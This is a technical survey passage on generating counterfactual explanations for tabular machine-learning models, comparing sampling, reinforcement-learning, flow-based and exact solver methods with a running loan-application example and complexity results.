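The available software may also differ from the published design. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) tested the CARLA library's version of C-CHVAE on the Adult census data, with age and sex as fixed features. It changed an average of 1.33 of these two features per person, although the original design generates only the free features.

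For differentiable models, TABCF has since replaced the random latent search with a gradient search. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) stays closer to C-CHVAE. It keeps the mixture of Gaussian distributions in the latent space but makes the mixture depend on the label.

### Learning from the model's replies

C-CHVAE trains its autoencoder in advance but still runs a new search for each applicant. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, who first presented their method in 2021, also train a network to do the search (*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). This network, the actor, receives the applicant's record, the current prediction, the desired prediction and any constraints. It outputs a latent point, which a decoder turns into a counterfactual.

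During training, one network, the actor, proposes counterfactuals, and the model labels each one. The reward is 1 for the desired class and 0 for any other. For a regressor, the reward grows as the prediction approaches the target. The model supplies no gradient, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and its gradient is used to improve the actor's proposals. The method therefore works for random forests and boosted trees.

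The actor minimises

−Q + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_consist

where Q is the reward that the critic predicts. L_sparsity is the cost function. It adds the absolute changes in the standardised numerical features to the number of changed categories, so one change of category costs as much as one standard deviation, or 15,000 of income in the loan example. L_consist penalises counterfactuals that the encoder maps to a different latent point from the one they came from. Samoilescu and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in all their experiments. Because the cost acts only during training, a bank that wanted a different exchange rate would have to train the actor again.

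Constraints are flexible because training uses random ones, so the actor learns to handle new ones. For a numerical feature, two values give the permitted decrease and increase as fractions of the feature's range. If the range of incomes is 100,000, an applicant who could earn at most 20,000 more would enter 0 and 0.2. For a categorical feature such as housing, the mask (1, 1, 0) allows renting and owning but not free housing. A final step clips numbers to their limits and excludes forbidden categories.

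Training can require many queries. The actor trains for 100,000 steps with batches of 128 records. If each step tests a new batch, the model labels 12.8 million proposals, about as many as MOC would need for 3,700 applicants. After training, each explanation needs only one query, to get the applicant's current prediction, so the finished counterfactual is not checked. In tests with five types of classifier, between 98% and 99% of counterfactuals were valid on four datasets, but only 87% were valid on forest cover data with seven classes.

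Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, train a different kind of policy, which raises or lowers one feature at a time by a fixed step. Giving the policy the model's current prediction produced significantly more valid counterfactuals, but it requires querying the model after every step. The reward is 10 for changing the class, minus penalties for the number of changed features and for the cosine distance, which is at most 1 and so has little weight against validity. For most of their datasets, the method numbers the categories and moves between neighbouring numbers, even when the categories have no natural order.

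### MCCE: sample first, apply the cost afterwards

The method of Redelmeier and colleagues, MCCE, generates many realistic records for each person and then discards the unsuitable ones. It samples features one after another, given the fixed features and the values it has already drawn. If the applicant's job is fixed, for example, it uses

p(income, duration, housing | job) = p(income | job) × p(duration | job, income) × p(housing | job, income, duration)

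Each factor comes from a conditional inference tree, which uses statistical tests to split past records into groups. To draw a type of housing, MCCE finds the group that matches the job, income and duration already set, then copies the housing of a random record in that group. This works the same way for numbers and categories, so the method needs neither one-hot encoding nor rounding.

In the experiments, MCCE draws 50,000 records per person. It removes those without the desired prediction, keeps the ones that change the fewest features, and returns the one with the smallest Gower distance. The way Gower distance weighs numerical against categorical changes therefore matters only when candidates tie for the fewest changed features. If the sample includes A, B and C, MCCE removes C because it changes two features, then chooses A over B because A's distance is 0.05 and B's is 0.25.

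The sample has to be large because features stay unchanged only by chance. Suppose MCCE has a 1% chance of drawing an income of exactly 30,000, then a 10% chance of drawing a duration of 48 months, and then a 20% chance of drawing owned housing. B would make up 0.02% of the sample, or about 10 records in 50,000. Five more numerical features, each with a 10% chance of staying the same, would reduce the expected number to 0.0001, and MCCE would almost certainly return a less sparse counterfactual.

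Sampling is most useful when data are scarce. Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE with a baseline that applies the same filter to real records, much as WhatIf does. With only 100 past records from Adult, the baseline found a valid counterfactual for 13% of people, while MCCE found one for everyone, because it can combine values from different records. With all the data, the baseline found one for 93% of people. The experiment reduced every categorical feature to two values, so it doesn't test features with many categories.

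MCCE isn't especially fast, taking about 39 minutes for 1,000 people in the Adult dataset. The 2024 version models the decision together with the features, so it can concentrate on records likely to receive the desired prediction. It also handles features with more than two categories. Aas (2026), one of MCCE's developers, gives a 17-year-old widowed professor as an example of what a method can produce when it ignores dependence between features.

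### CountARFactuals: choose the unchanged features before sampling

*CountARFactuals* still samples and filters records, but it first fixes some features at the applicant's values so that it doesn't have to draw them by chance. It generates the records with an adversarial random forest. In training, a random forest first learns to distinguish crude artificial records from real ones. The method then draws better artificial records from the leaves of this forest, trains a new forest to distinguish those from real ones, and repeats until the forest can no longer tell them apart.

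At that point, the features are roughly independent within each leaf. The density of a record x is then

p(x) = Σ_l π_l Π_j p_{l,j}(x_j)

where the sum runs over the leaves that contain x, π_l is the share of the data in leaf l, and p_{l,j} is the distribution of feature j in that leaf. For income, this is a density, and for housing, it is a list of category frequencies.

The method treats the model's prediction as one more feature, so it can sample records given the prediction "approve". Suppose it fixes housing at "rented" and samples a new income, and that two leaves contain equal shares of the data. In the first leaf, 80% of people rent and 10% are approved. In the second, 20% rent and 90% are approved. The weights of the leaves are proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so 31% of the sampled incomes come from the first leaf and 69% from the second.

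In the example, a sample can be invalid because the forest treats income and approval as independent within the first leaf, so it may draw an income typical of the 90% whom the model refuses. The method therefore checks every candidate with the real model. It keeps the valid ones that no other candidate dominates, with Gower's distance as one of the criteria, as in MOC. To choose which features may change, it favours those with a strong effect on the applicant's prediction.

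An example with coffee data shows how the method handles related categories. One counterfactual turned a poor coffee from Taiwan into a good one by changing the country to Colombia, the variety from Typica to Caturra, and the altitude from 800 to 1,736 metres. Caturra was the most common variety among the Colombian coffees in the data. On artificial data, the method was faster on average than NICE and MOC when all three were set to return many candidates.

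A second version uses the forest inside MOC to propose mutations and to measure plausibility, in place of the distance to the nearest record. The forest's measure had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for MOC's original measure.

### DiCoFlex: learn from the nearest approved records

DiCoFlex uses a conditional normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into records through reversible steps. The network takes the applicant's record, the desired class and the user's preferences as conditions. Different noise gives different counterfactuals for the same applicant.

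Training a network to map refused applications to approved ones requires examples of such pairs, but the data contain no official counterfactual for anyone. Furman and colleagues therefore pair each record with its K nearest neighbours among the records that the model puts in the target class. The flow learns to make such neighbours likely, by minimising

−E[log p_θ(x′ | x, y′, p, m)]

where x′ is a neighbour of x in the target class y′, and p and m are the user's settings. The cost function enters through the definition of "nearest":

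d(x, x′) = α Σ m_j |x_j − x′_j|^p + Σ (1 − m_j) |x_j − x′_j|^p

The mask m_j is 1 for features that should stay the same, and a large α makes changes to them expensive. The exponent p controls sparsity. At p = 2, the distance is the squared Euclidean one, and at p = 0.01, almost any change in a column costs nearly 1. With range-scaled numbers, one-hot categories and no mask, the costs in the loan example are:

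| Exponent | A: income | B: housing | C: income and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.028 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.95 |

With the lower exponent, A has the lowest cost instead of C, because A changes only one number. The cost of changing housing also falls from 50 times the cost of A to about twice. This probably helps explain a side effect in the experiments by Furman and colleagues, where lowering p from 2 to 0.01 raised the share of changed categories on four of five datasets, including from 41% to 64% on Lending Club.

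Users can change p and the mask without retraining, as long as training included similar settings, but both act only as preferences. On the Adult dataset, a mask reduced the share of counterfactuals that changed the person's sex from 20% to 4.5%, and the share that changed age by more than 5% of its range from 83% to 7%. A bank that must never suggest a change of sex would still have to filter the results.

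*CounterFlowNet* (2026) removes the need for pairs. Its generator picks a feature and then a new value, and learns to produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to a user-defined reward, which can include validity, sparsity, proximity and plausibility.

### FlowCF: leave most features exactly as they are

DiCoFlex encourages small numerical changes but rarely leaves a number unchanged. FlowCF, from October 2026, adds a second network that selects which changes to keep. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi train it in three steps, using a surrogate that imitates the bank's model.

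**Step 1: learn where to move.** FlowCF pairs each refused record x₀ with its ten nearest approved records, using L1 distance for numbers and the count of mismatches for categories. It then picks random points on the straight line from x₀ to an approved record x₁ and trains a network to predict the whole displacement, x₁ − x₀, from each point. This is flow matching, and it suits numbers. For categories, the network predicts the endpoint instead, as a probability for each category. The loss is

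L_flow = E[ ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ_cat CE(μ, x₁) ] + λ_val L_val

where v is the predicted numerical displacement and μ the predicted category probabilities. The cross-entropy CE is small when μ gives a high probability to the approved record's category. L_val is DiCE's hinge loss, applied to the surrogate's output. The weights are λ_cat = 1 and λ_val = 2.

FlowCF moves the applicant's record in a single step. The squared error is lowest for the average of the displacements to the ten neighbours, which may not match any of them. If five neighbours earn 20,000 more and five have loans that are ten months shorter, the average is 10,000 more income and a loan five months shorter. In the loan example, either full change would raise the score by 0.20, and so would the average. If a model required one of the two changes in full, the average could fail, and only the validity term would correct it.

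**Step 2: learn which changes to keep.** FlowCF freezes the first network and trains the gate, which outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for each feature:

x′ = (1 − g) x + g F(x), with g = σ(a/τ)

Here F(x) is the result of step 1, a is the gate network's raw output, σ is the logistic function and τ is 0.2. A gate of 0 keeps the applicant's value, and a gate of 1 applies the change in full. The gate's loss is

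L_gate = L_val + 0.3 Σ g_c + 0.375 ( Σ_num g_c |v_c| + Σ_cat g_c p_c )

where p_c is the probability that the predicted endpoint gives to categories other than the original one. The second term penalises every open gate, and the third penalises large changes.

Suppose that step 1 proposes 21,000 more income, a loan that is 6 months shorter, a 70% probability of owning a home and a 40% probability of a permanent job. In standard deviations, the numerical changes are 1.4 and 0.8. Assume also that the surrogate reproduces the model's scores and that job type has no effect on them. During training, the surrogate scores the fractional housing values (0.3, 0.7, 0), which gives these losses:

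| Open gates | Score | Validity loss | Cost of changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Income | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| Duration | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 1.92 |
| Housing | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Housing and duration | 0.77 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| All four | 0.98 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Opening only the housing gate gives the lowest total. A well-trained gate network might output +1 for housing and −1 for the other three features, giving gates of 0.993 and 0.007. A gate of 0.007 would still raise income by about 140, so after training, FlowCF rounds each gate to 0 or 1, which leaves income at exactly 30,000. For housing, it picks the most probable category, "owned". The applicant receives B, which the bank's model scores at 0.80.

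The cost function again sets an exchange rate between numerical and categorical changes. If the numerical features are in standard deviations, a change of category that the network predicts with certainty adds as much to the cost as one standard deviation, or 15,000 of income. At a probability of 0.7, the same change adds as much as 10,500 of income, although the applicant would still have to buy a house. The cost thus depends partly on how common home ownership is among similar approved customers.

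**Step 3: shorten the remaining changes.** FlowCF now freezes the gate and trains the first network again, with the loss

L_joint = L_val + 0.375 L_prox + 0.05 E[ ‖F(x) − F₁(x)‖² ]

L_prox is the bracketed expression in the gate's loss, and F₁ is the network after step 1. The last term prevents the changes from moving too far from those the network learned from real records.

Suppose an applicant's only open gate is income, and step 1 proposed a rise of 50,000, for a score of 0.80. The hinge loss is zero at scores of about 0.73 and above, so without the last term, step 3 would reduce the rise to about 43,000. A rise of 20,000 would reach the bank's threshold of 0.50, but step 3 would keep the extra 23,000 as a safety margin, because below 43,000 the hinge loss would grow faster than the proximity cost falls.

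Keeping a gate closed during training guarantees that a feature such as country of birth never changes. Personal constraints are harder to handle, because neither network takes them as an input. If this applicant cannot buy a home and the bank closes the housing gate afterwards, the result is the original application, unchanged. Samoilescu and colleagues' generator and DiCoFlex can be used to look for a different change without retraining.

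FlowCF also returns only one counterfactual per person, while DiCoFlex can sample many. But FlowCF changed far fewer numerical features than the methods it was compared with in its own paper.

### Which generators still need the model?

All these methods can explain a model without its gradients, but they differ in how often they query it for each explanation:

| Method | Queries per explanation | Where the cost enters |
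|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | one per sampled point until the label changes | distance in the latent space |
| Samoilescu and colleagues | one, for the current prediction | loss during training |
| MCCE | up to 50,000 in the experiments | filter after sampling |
| CountARFactuals | at least one per candidate | filter after sampling |
| DiCoFlex | none to generate, up to 100 to filter | choice of neighbours for training |
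| FlowCF | none | choice of neighbours, gate and final training |

DiCoFlex's place in the table depends on whether filtering counts as part of the method. Furman and colleagues describe it as working without access to the model, which is true of the generator once the training data have labels. In their experiments, however, they generated up to 100 candidates per person and used the model to select valid ones, so the reported validity of 100% is a result of the generator and the filter together. If each candidate independently had only a 5% chance of being valid, more than 99% of people would still get at least one valid candidate out of 100.

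FlowCF has no such filter, so its results depend on the surrogate. If the surrogate approves applicants with an income of at least 45,000 but the bank's model requires 50,000, an applicant could follow FlowCF's advice and still be refused. For the real model, 84% of FlowCF's counterfactuals were valid on the credit default data and 89% on the bank marketing data. The surrogate may not have caused every failure, since rounding the gates and categories can also change the prediction, and the generator may perform worse on new people than on its training data. The experiments don't separate these causes. They also used a neural network as the real model, which a neural surrogate may imitate more easily than it would a random forest.

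LORE, an older method that fits a simple surrogate around each person's record, did much worse in the tests by Samoilescu and colleagues. Only 10% to 26% of its counterfactuals were valid, which they attribute to a poor approximation of the model's decision boundary. They cut LORE's search population to a tenth of its default size to save time, but report that this made no significant difference.

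A bank can catch these failures by querying its model once per counterfactual, then run a slower search for the applicants whose counterfactuals fail. At FlowCF's validity rate on the credit default data, that would be 159 of 1,000 applicants. Using MOC for them would bring the total to about 560,000 queries, compared with 3.5 million if MOC were used for all 1,000. An outside party with no access to the model cannot run this check, so it should present its counterfactuals as suggestions that may fail.

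Checking does not help if the bank later replaces its model, and the generator will have learned from outdated predictions. In *AVCG*, Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) train their generator against a distribution of plausible models instead of just one. They report that its counterfactuals usually remain valid when the model changes, and that the generator still needs only one pass per person.

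## When can the cheapest counterfactual be guaranteed?

A bank can use NICE, MOC or a trained generator to find a change that wins approval, but it cannot rule out a cheaper change that the method never tried. Exact methods can rule this out by passing the whole problem to a solver, a general-purpose program that analyzes entire ranges of inputs at once. The solver needs the model itself, written as formulas or equations, and on some models it runs for hours.

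### MACE: bisecting the distance

MACE, a method by Karimi and colleagues, translates the model, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas. It then calls a satisfiability solver, which either returns values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

Suppose the bank's model is a small decision tree that approves all homeowners, and approves other people only if their income is at least 50,000. The formula for approval is

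(housing = owned) or (housing ≠ owned and income ≥ 50,000)

A second formula requires the counterfactual to be within Gower's distance δ of the applicant. A third sets the constraints, for example that housing has exactly one type and country of birth stays the same. MACE joins the three formulas with "and", so each call to the solver determines whether a permitted counterfactual exists within distance δ.

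The distance lies between 0 and 1, so MACE starts with these bounds and tests the midpoint. A yes lowers the upper bound to the midpoint, and a no raises the lower bound to it. For the applicant who rents and earns 30,000, the search could run as follows:

| Call | Distance tested | Solver's answer | New bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes: owned housing | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | yes: owned housing | 0 to 0.25 |
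| 3 | 0.125 | yes: income of 70,000 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | yes: income of 54,000 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | no | 0.0313 to 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0469 | no | 0.0469 to 0.0625 |
| 7 | 0.0547 | yes: income of 51,000 | 0.0469 to 0.0547 |

With a tolerance ε of 0.01, MACE stops here, because the bounds are less than 0.01 apart. The applicant's counterfactual is an income of 51,000, which is 1,000 more than necessary. The "no" in call 6 proves that every counterfactual is more than 0.0469 away. More precision requires few extra calls. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 calls and one of 0.00001 takes 17, after which the income is at most 4 too high.

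For a neural network with ReLU neurons, the formula needs two cases per neuron, because a ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With only 20 hidden neurons, the network in Karimi and colleagues' experiments has about a million combinations of cases. The solver can discard many of them together, though not always quickly.

### How much closer were MACE's counterfactuals?

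Karimi and colleagues trained four types of model on the Adult, credit card default and COMPAS data. For each combination of model, dataset and distance, they explained 500 unfavourable predictions. They compared MACE with three other methods:

- returning the nearest past record with the other prediction, much as WhatIf does
- Feature Tweaking, a heuristic for trees and forests
- Actionable Recourse, which handles linear models

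MACE and the nearest-record method found a counterfactual every time. The original version of Feature Tweaking never returned one with values of the right type and range, so the researchers added a step to correct its candidates. Even then, coverage was uneven:

| Method and model | Adult | Credit default | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking, decision tree | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Feature Tweaking, random forest | 0% | 99% | 100% |
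| Actionable Recourse, logistic regression | 18% (L1), 0.4% (L∞) | 100% | 100% |

The next table gives the average percentage by which MACE, with a tolerance of 0.00001, shortened the distance. Each cell lists the results for L0, L1 and L∞ and covers only people for whom both methods found a counterfactual.

| Compared with | Model | Adult | Credit default | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | decision tree | 47, 81, 72 | 67, 96, 94 | 1, 5, 5 |
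| Nearest record | random forest | 51, 82, 71 | 68, 97, 96 | 1, 6, 6 |
| Nearest record | logistic regression | 62, 93, 88 | 80, 82, 81 | 3, 6, 6 |
| Nearest record | neural network | 60, 93, 93 | 77, 96, 96 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Feature Tweaking | decision tree | none found | 53, 97, 96 | 15, 55, 54 |
| Feature Tweaking | random forest | none found | 53, 96, 96 | 4, 28, 27 |
| Actionable Recourse | logistic regression | –, 5, 91 | –, 42, 71 | –, 10, 38 |

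On COMPAS, the nearest record was almost as close as MACE's counterfactual, probably because the data have only five features and past records cover most combinations of values. On the credit default data, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the improvement over the nearest record from 61% to 97% for the random forest under L1. The nearest counterfactuals were evidently so close that an error of 0.001 was large relative to their distance.

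MACE was slow on neural networks. With a tolerance of 0.001, its average time per explanation ranged from 9 to 69 seconds for random forests. For the neural network, it ranged from 79 seconds on COMPAS to about nine and a half hours on Adult under L1.

### Russell's mixed polytope

Some features can take either a numerical or a categorical value. In credit data from FICO, the months since a person's last missed payment can be a number or one of three codes, such as −7 for "condition not met" and −9 for "no bureau record". The usual encoding has one numerical column and a 0-or-1 column for each code. A search that treats these columns as independent could set two code columns to 1 at once.

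Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, prevents this with a set of linear constraints that he calls the mixed polytope. With consistent symbols for the bounds, which the printed version mixes up, the constraints for this feature are

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d_c = 1

c = F − l + u

0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) d_c

0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) d_c

Here d₁ to d₃ stand for the codes, d_c is 1 when the feature is a number, and c is the numerical column. L and U are the ends of the numerical range, F is a fixed filler value, and l and u measure how far c lies below or above F.

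Take L = 0, U = 80 and F = 7. If d_c is 1, all three codes must be 0, and l can be up to 7 and u up to 73, so c can be any number from 0 to 80. If d_c is 0, l and u are both 0, c stays at 7, and exactly one code is 1.

Every corner of this region is a valid state. But the classifier must also return the desired class, and this constraint can cut the region so that the cheapest point has a fractional d, such as 0.5. Russell therefore requires each d to be exactly 0 or 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. He also lets the score pass the threshold instead of requiring it to equal the threshold, because changing a category can make the score jump over it.

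Solvers for such programs use the fractional categories that cause problems for gradient searches. For the applicant who can change neither income nor duration, the point (0.6, 0.4, 0) scored 0.50. If a full change of category costs 1, this point costs 0.4, which is a lower bound on the cost of any real counterfactual. The solver then splits the problem in two, with "owned" fixed at 1 in one part and at 0 in the other. The cheapest solution costs 1 in both parts, since free housing also scores 0.50, so the minimum is 1. In larger problems, the solver discards any part whose lower bound exceeds the cost of a counterfactual it has already found.

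### Forests and other trained models as constraints

Russell's program covers linear classifiers. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) extends the approach to random forests and boosted trees with a method named OCEAN. Its variables trace one path through each tree, from the root to a leaf. Constraints ensure that all paths agree on the same feature values, so the applicant cannot be a renter in one tree and an owner in another. Another constraint requires the combined score of the leaves to favour the desired class. The cost function can include a separate weight for each category and for increases and decreases in each number.

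Parmentier and Vidal tested OCEAN on eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees and 20 people per dataset. OCEAN found the optimum in 0.5 to 3 seconds on average. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and exceeded the 900-second limit on the other four, so it achieves full coverage only if its solver finishes. Feature Tweaking was no faster than OCEAN, and where it found counterfactuals, their total distance was 1.4 to 31.7 times the optimum.

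*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that trees only compare numbers with thresholds. If a forest splits income only at 35,000 and 50,000, it treats 36,000 and 49,000 the same. The solver therefore chooses among three income intervals, and the cost of moving to another interval is the distance to its nearest edge. On soft-voting forests, which average the trees' scores, this method took a median of 3.4 seconds on the German credit data, compared with 13.9 for OCEAN.

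Both methods proved optimality for more than 99% of the queries in the main comparison, and MACE was the fastest exact method in only one of 3,380 comparisons. If time runs out, both can return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum cost. For example, if the counterfactual has a cost of 0.060 and the lower bound is 0.055, its cost is at most about 9% above the minimum.

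The same approach works for other types of model. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, use software that automatically translates trained linear models, support vector machines, trees, forests, boosted trees and ReLU networks into constraints. For a classifier, the constraint sets the prediction to the desired class, and for a regressor, it sets a minimum or maximum value. Softmax and sigmoid functions are not linear, but *CONFEX* (2025) points out that the encoding can omit one at the end of a network because the scores before it already determine the class.

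### Why no method is fast on every model

*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) proves that even deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterfactual is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as satisfiability, for which every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. For any formula with yes-or-no variables, one can build a model that approves exactly the inputs that make the formula true, so finding an approved input means finding values that satisfy the formula. The result assumes that running the model and checking whether its output meets the target are both quick.

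A bank can usually find some counterfactual easily, because any approved customer in its records is one if the applicant can change all the features that differ. Finding the cheapest counterfactual is harder, and how hard depends on the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the known results, nearly all of which assume yes-or-no features. The task is easy for linear classifiers and single decision trees, but NP-hard for ReLU networks and tree ensembles.

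With a single tree, a program can find the cheapest way to reach each leaf that predicts approval, then pick the cheapest of these. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most have conditions that contradict each other.

How hard it is to find the closest counterfactual also depends on the distance measure. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with numerical features, the problem is easy under Euclidean distance but NP-complete under L1. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) therefore uses a convex program, which solvers handle efficiently, for Euclidean distance and a mixed-integer program for L1.

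Artelt and colleagues also prove that finding even a good approximation can be intractable. They consider Wachter and colleagues' objective, with a weight on the distance term, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. The proof uses a model that outputs 0 if the input satisfies a formula and an enormous number otherwise. The target is 0, so any input that doesn't satisfy the formula has a huge loss, and an approximate solution would have to satisfy it.

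The proof relies on the difficulty of finding any counterfactual at all, so the result is less discouraging for a bank that already has records of approved applicants. With 20 yes-or-no features, an approved record differs from the applicant in at most 20 features, and every counterfactual differs in at least one. The record therefore changes at most 20 times as many features as the sparsest counterfactual, which is a weak guarantee but far from exponential. Artelt and colleagues cite an older result about minimizing the distance itself. For a ReLU network with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, or about 7 for 1,000 neurons, unless P = NP.

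Gradient searches have a similar limitation. Spooner and colleagues show that even finding a point where such a search can no longer improve is among the hardest problems in the class CLS. No efficient algorithm is known for these problems. The result assumes a differentiable model and continuous inputs.

All these results concern the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee for fast heuristics such as DiCE and MOC but do not show that these heuristics usually do badly. *DASH* (2026) gives some evidence about ordinary cases for the heuristic it introduces for neural networks. A time-limited exact solver certified the optimum in 3,448 of 9,000 tabular cases, and the heuristic came within 1% of the optimum in 82.7% of those 3,448. Its accuracy on the remaining cases, which may well be harder, is unknown. Artelt and colleagues recommend more research on average performance and note that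 little is known about the difficulty of problems with continuous features.

### Guarantees from queries alone

To prove that no cheaper counterfactual exists, MACE and the integer programs must account for inputs that nobody has submitted to the model. This requires the model's thresholds or weights, so MACE is "model-agnostic" only in that it handles many types of model. An auditor who can only query the model, and knows nothing else about it, cannot rule out a cheaper counterfactual among the untested inputs.

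Knowing that the model is monotone can be enough to guarantee a counterfactual with the fewest changes. In a monotone model, each feature's values have an order, and moving up that order never turns an approval into a refusal. An auditor can therefore check whether changing income alone would lead to approval with one query, using the highest possible income. Testing each feature this way, then each pair, and so on, finds the smallest number of changes needed for approval. With 100 features and a minimum of three changes, this can take 166,750 queries.

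Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, reduce the number to

S^O(Δ) · log d

where d is the number of features, Δ is the smallest number of changes that works, and S is the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity is the largest number of features that could each flip the prediction alone, for any one input. It is often much smaller than d. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every monotone model. Their guarantee holds with high probability and covers only how many features change, so it treats an income rise of 1,000 and one of 50,000 as equal. Housing would also need an order that the model respects.

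### A minimum under one cost function

An exact solver minimises whichever cost function it is given. Karimi and colleagues used MACE to explain a random forest's predictions on the Adult dataset under three distances. The nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13% of cases under L0, 20% under L1 and 84% under L∞. L∞ counts only the largest change, so once one feature has changed, smaller changes to age add nothing to the cost. Each counterfactual was optimal to within the tolerance, but the choice of distance largely determined whether it changed the person's age.

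An optimum can also be absurd if the constraints are incomplete. In an example from German credit data, Maragno and colleagues first asked only for the desired class, valid categories and the smallest Euclidean distance. The optimal counterfactual had a negative loan amount. Further constraints can exclude such results, but too many can leave no counterfactual, so Maragno and colleagues recommend adding them one at a time.

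## What counts as a counterfactual when the model predicts a number?

A counterfactual for a classifier has to cross a decision boundary, such as the one between refusing a loan and approving it, but a regressor has no such boundary. If the model predicts an interest rate, an extra 10 of income might lower the rate from 9% to 8.999%, which changes the prediction but is useless as an explanation. Spooner and colleagues observe that the usual definition of a counterfactual therefore admits inputs that hardly differ from the original. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, also gives the missing boundary as the reason counterfactuals are less straightforward for regression. Someone has to decide which predictions count as a success before the search can begin.

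### Target values, intervals and minimum changes

One option is to name a target value, such as a rate of 7%. Wachter and colleagues' objective already allows this because it penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the target. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) accept any prediction within a tolerance that the user sets, because a search rarely hits a number exactly.

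As with the loan score, a small λ leaves the search short of the target, and here no fixed λ closes the gap completely. Suppose each percentage point off the rate takes 10,000 of extra income, which adds 0.1 to the range-scaled distance. For a rate r between 7% and 9%, the objective is

λ(r − 7)² + 0.1(9 − r)

and its minimum is at r = 7 + 0.05/λ. The result is 7.5% with λ = 0.1 and 7.05% with λ = 1, but never exactly 7%. A classifier that misses its threshold by a little still refuses the loan, whereas a borrower may be happy with 7.05%. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, accordingly treats λ as a statement of how large a miss is tolerable. The right λ also depends on units. If the model gives the rate as 0.07 instead of 7, the squared miss is 10,000 times smaller, and λ has to be 10,000 times larger to produce the same counterfactual.

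In a test with two simulated numerical features, Kinjo set the target at the 90th percentile of the outcomes and gave the loss a weight of 1. Direct minimisation left the prediction about 0.11 from the target, roughly a third of the standard deviation of the noise in the data. Imprecise use of the advice was a more serious problem. When Kinjo simulated it by adding small random errors to the recommended values, the prediction stayed within the tolerance in only 54% of trials with ten features. A more cautious rule based on the worst 10% of such errors raised this to 97.5% but more than doubled the distance from the factual, from 1.47 to 3.25.

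Kinjo's measure also counts a prediction above the target as a miss, even if the person would welcome it. A target interval avoids this. Dandl and colleagues, like Rasouli and Yu, set the penalty to zero inside the interval and to the distance from the nearest edge outside it. If the applicant asks for a rate between 0% and 7%, a prediction of 8% has a penalty of 1, and predictions of 7% and 5% have none. *EvoMorph* (2026), which explains predictions from pulse signals, uses a similar rule and lets the user specify any set of acceptable outcomes.

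Intervals can also bring back arbitrary boundaries. In their regression experiment, Rasouli and Yu divide house prices at the quartiles and look for a counterfactual in the neighbouring quarter. A house priced just below a cut-off needs only a tiny increase to enter the next quarter, while one at the bottom of the same quarter needs an increase equal to the quarter's whole price range.

The third option is to require a minimum change from the current prediction. In a user study on house prices, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*) looked for changes that would lower a house's predicted value by 50,000. When only one direction counts, the target is an interval that depends on the person's current prediction. For someone paying 9%, a fall of at least one percentage point means a rate of 8% or less.

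The change has to be measured from the prediction, not the true value. Röber and colleagues describe their threshold both as 50,000 below the true value and as 50,000 below the predicted value. If a house is worth 400,000 and the model predicts 345,000, the first version sets the threshold at 350,000. The prediction for the unchanged house is already below that, so no change to the inputs is needed.

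### A slightly higher threshold

Any threshold can make the result sensitive to a tiny change in the request. Suppose a decision tree sets a rate of 9.0% for renters who earn less than 35,000, 8.1% for those who earn between 35,000 and 90,000, and 7.9% for those who earn 90,000 or more. Homeowners pay 7.5% at any income. With the scales used earlier, the applicant who rents and earns 30,000 gets these counterfactuals, with costs in brackets:

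| Requested fall in the rate | Range-scaled L1 | MAD-weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 points | income +5,000 (0.05) | income +5,000 (0.5) |
| At least 1.0 point | income +60,000 (0.60) | owned housing (1) |

Raising the request by a tenth of a point multiplies the extra income needed by 12 under one cost function, and under the other it changes the recommendation from a small pay rise to buying a home. If the bank had shown both targets and what each required, the applicant might well have preferred 8.1% with a little more income.

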